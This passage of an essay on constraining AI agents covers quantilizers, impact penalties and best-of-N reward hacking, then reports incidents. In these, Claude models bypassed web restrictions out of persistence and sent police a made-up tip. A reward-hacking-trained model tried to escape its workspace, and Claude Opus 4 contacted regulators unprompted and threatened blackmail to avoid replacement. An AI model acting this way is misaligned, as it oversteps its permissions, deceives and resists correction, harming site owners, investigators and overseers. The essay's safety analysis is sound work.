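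The system also keeps a probability for each of five search strategies. In one example, searching the surrounding region has a probability of 65 percent and searching waterways 12 percent. If a drone finds the missing child's red hat in a lake, the software multiplies the waterways figure by 1.8 and rescales all five to total 100 percent. This raises waterways to 20 percent and lowers the region to 59 percent. Because the region still has by far the highest probability, a person must approve a switch to the lake. If several strategies had been about equally likely, the drones could have switched among them and only told the operator. The drones get more freedom when the software is less certain, which is reasonable because switching between equally promising strategies risks little.

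In a simulated search, a person confirmed the switch and a drone found the child beside the lake. But each stage of the language model's reasoning took 30 to 45 seconds, the simulation left out collision avoidance, and the researchers had set many of the probabilities by hand. The result is evidence that the design is coherent, but it does not yet show that the design works on a mountain. The design's fixed limits, such as height and battery charge, also depend on a drone's worst failures being physical. They have no obvious counterpart for an agent that writes emails.

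### Avoiding extreme actions without listing them

Two older proposals try to keep an agent away from extreme actions that nobody has thought to forbid. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes one by its researcher Jessica Taylor in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected score, a maximiser, may choose something disastrous that the score fails to penalise. Taylor's alternative is a quantilizer, which follows this rule:

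1. Start with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely they are.
2. Rank the actions by expected score.
3. Pick at random, using the same weights, from the top fraction q.

Suppose an agent has to free up storage space, and its trusted distribution contains 1,000 equally likely actions that human administrators might take. One of these actions deletes a customer's only backup, which would cost $1 million, but it ranks first because it frees the most space.

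| Rule | Chance of deleting the backup | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the administrators | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 1 in 100 | $10,000 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 1 in 10 | $100,000 |
| Maximiser | Certain | $1,000,000 |

A quantilizer makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as it is in the trusted distribution. For any cost C that is never negative, it follows that

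expected C under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected C under the trusted distribution.

The designers don't have to know what C is. If people rarely do a terrible thing, a quantilizer will rarely do it either, even if nobody has listed it.

This guarantee gives less protection if the agent acts often. Over 100 independent decisions like the one above, the administrators have about a 10 percent chance of deleting at least one backup, while the quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a 63 percent chance. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected scores.

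*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would choose the acceptable risk. A developer can improve performance by lowering q a little at a time, until the agent suddenly fails. A quantilizer also has no special reason to build other agents that follow the same rule. How to train a quantilizer at all is an open question, according to a reply to a reader in Forethought's newsletter.

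Developers already use a relative of the method, best-of-N, in which a model generates N answers and a scoring program picks the best. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, as this selection gets stronger, the true quality of the chosen answers rises and then falls, because the program increasingly picks answers it has overrated. Favouring the highest scorers less strongly helps. However, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found only a modest benefit in robots. They completed 43.8 percent of tasks safely without any selection, and 8 to 9 percentage points more with the better settings. Favouring high scorers only very weakly lost most of that gain. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that such methods have limits because optimising less hard doesn't make an unreliable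 score more accurate.

The other proposal is to penalise an agent for changing the world too much. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) gives the agent the goal

U = u − μR,

where u measures success at the task, R measures impact and μ sets how much impact matters. The task score has a maximum, so that the agent can't justify a huge impact with a huge success. Suppose deleting old files scores u = 1 with an impact of 6, and compressing them scores 0.8 with an impact of 1. If μ is 0.1, compressing wins by 0.7 to 0.4. If μ is 0.01, deleting wins, and if μ is 1, the agent does best by doing nothing.

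Choosing μ is easier than defining R. An agent that books the last hotel room in town changes little physically, but it leaves the next traveller without a room. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, developed a method that makes an agent preserve its ability to pursue other goals. The method produced cautious behaviour in simple grid worlds and in more complex ones based on Conway's Game of Life, but these are all much simpler than a company's email system. A review of the field, *Low impact agency* (2023), found the approach promising but concluded that researchers still have trouble even defining low impact.

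### When an agent treats a limit as an obstacle

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) groups the actions into four kinds: running commands on an outside server without permission, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data behind a restriction, and getting around limits on Claude's own web tool. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the cases much less serious than the earlier security incidents.

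According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, most of this behaviour was what Anthropic calls persistence. When Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Many of the tasks were unclear or impossible, and in the cases described in detail, no task called for an attack.

A robotaxi can cross a boundary too, but it doesn't look for a way across. The Waymo cars that drove into construction zones had misread the closure or ranked their rules badly. A gap in a car's envelope does harm only when the car happens to encounter it, so past failure rates are some guide to future ones. An agent that keeps trying alternatives is searching for gaps. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one, 500 independent attempts have a 39 percent chance of finding at least one. A more capable agent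 may need far fewer attempts, so a limit that held for last year's model may not hold for this year's.

Extra margin also helps agents less than it helps cars. A car can leave 20 percent more stopping distance in case its brakes are weak, but a permission isn't a quantity that can be given a margin. Developers may also make agents more persistent without meaning to. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies ways to stop small agents from repeating failed actions, and warns that an agent that keeps trying new actions may do more damage than one that gets stuck. It recommends keeping step limits and requiring confirmation for actions with side effects.

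Training can also teach agents to get around limits. In reward hacking, a model finds a shortcut that earns the training reward without doing the task as intended. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that Anthropic found reward hacking, broken tasks or other faults in more than 10 percent of the training environments it was using. To measure the effect, the company trained a model on 80 environments that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, the model then tried to escape its workspace and attack other systems. Neither the same model before that training nor Anthropic's released models did this to a comparable degree.

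Developers can reduce the problem at its source by repairing or removing environments that reward workarounds, as Anthropic is doing. Anthropic has also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards work. Its new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases in the company's tests. That is encouraging, but the tools' designers already knew about those cases, and Waymo's corrections for construction zones didn't prevent the next incidents.

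### Narrow the task or train judgement?

One response to these failures is to narrow an agent's job until rules are enough. The travel agent would choose from an approved list of flights and hotels and do nothing else. Its developers could test it thoroughly, and an outsider could inspect its permissions without trusting its reasoning. The permissions would also limit the damage from a bad decision. This is the original form of the avoidance strategy, and it is hard to improve on for routine work.

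Restricting what an agent can do removes more of its usefulness as its job gets broader, and written rules leave gaps. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, it sent the Philadelphia police a tip about a sighting it had made up. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered it more than two months later. Developers can add a rule against submitting forms, but then the agent can't book a hotel. They want an agent that can recognize that booking a hotel is acceptable and giving the police false evidence about a killing is not.

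A clear rule doesn't help if the agent misjudges when the rule applies. In another test, the same model was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. According to a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks that clearly stating targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures, but that users give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

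Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which sets out the character and values the company wants the model to have, mostly takes the other approach. It emphasises cultivating judgement because rules can't anticipate every situation and lead to bad results when a model follows them rigidly where they don't serve their purpose. It also includes a few absolute limits, such as never helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. In these cases the company values predictability over flexibility, because an error could be catastrophic and a clever argument might mislead the model. The limits restrict only what Claude itself does, so it can always obey all of them at once by declining to act, which means they can't conflict in Marcus's terms.

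The evidence on trained judgement is mixed. In a test in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 was working for a fictional drug company when it found signs of falsified trial data. Without being asked to report anything, it wrote to two federal regulators and a newsroom, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*. Some people would admire an employee who did that, but an employee could first have asked colleagues whether there was an innocent explanation. A model used by thousands of companies might also act on the same misunderstanding in many of them.

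In another of the 2025 tests, the model threatened in 84 percent of runs to reveal an engineer's private information to avoid being replaced. Anthropic now attributes this mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival, and says it has eliminated the behaviour in newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If so, training can correct a serious failure of judgement once developers have found it. But newer models failed in other ways in the 2026 incidents, and Anthropic says training alone may not be enough, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*. The company therefore combines training with restricted access and monitoring.

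That combination is the most defensible policy for now, because the two methods fail in different ways. Suppose an airline cancels the employee's flight at midnight and the only seat left costs $1,700, which is $200 over the limit. An agent with rules alone stops, and the employee may miss the conference. A persistent agent without good judgement might split the fare into two payments, each under the limit. An agent with good judgement would recognise that the decision belongs to someone else, so it would keep to the limit, wake the employee and ask.

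Stopping to ask is a good fallback for an agent booking a flight, because it can wait without making anything worse. It is a poor fallback for an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database, because neither the old system nor the new one is complete. Developers can avoid some of these situations by having the agent work on a copy and switch over only at the end, so that it can stop safely at almost any point. This follows Kletz's approach to design, and doesn't require anyone to list everything the agent might do.
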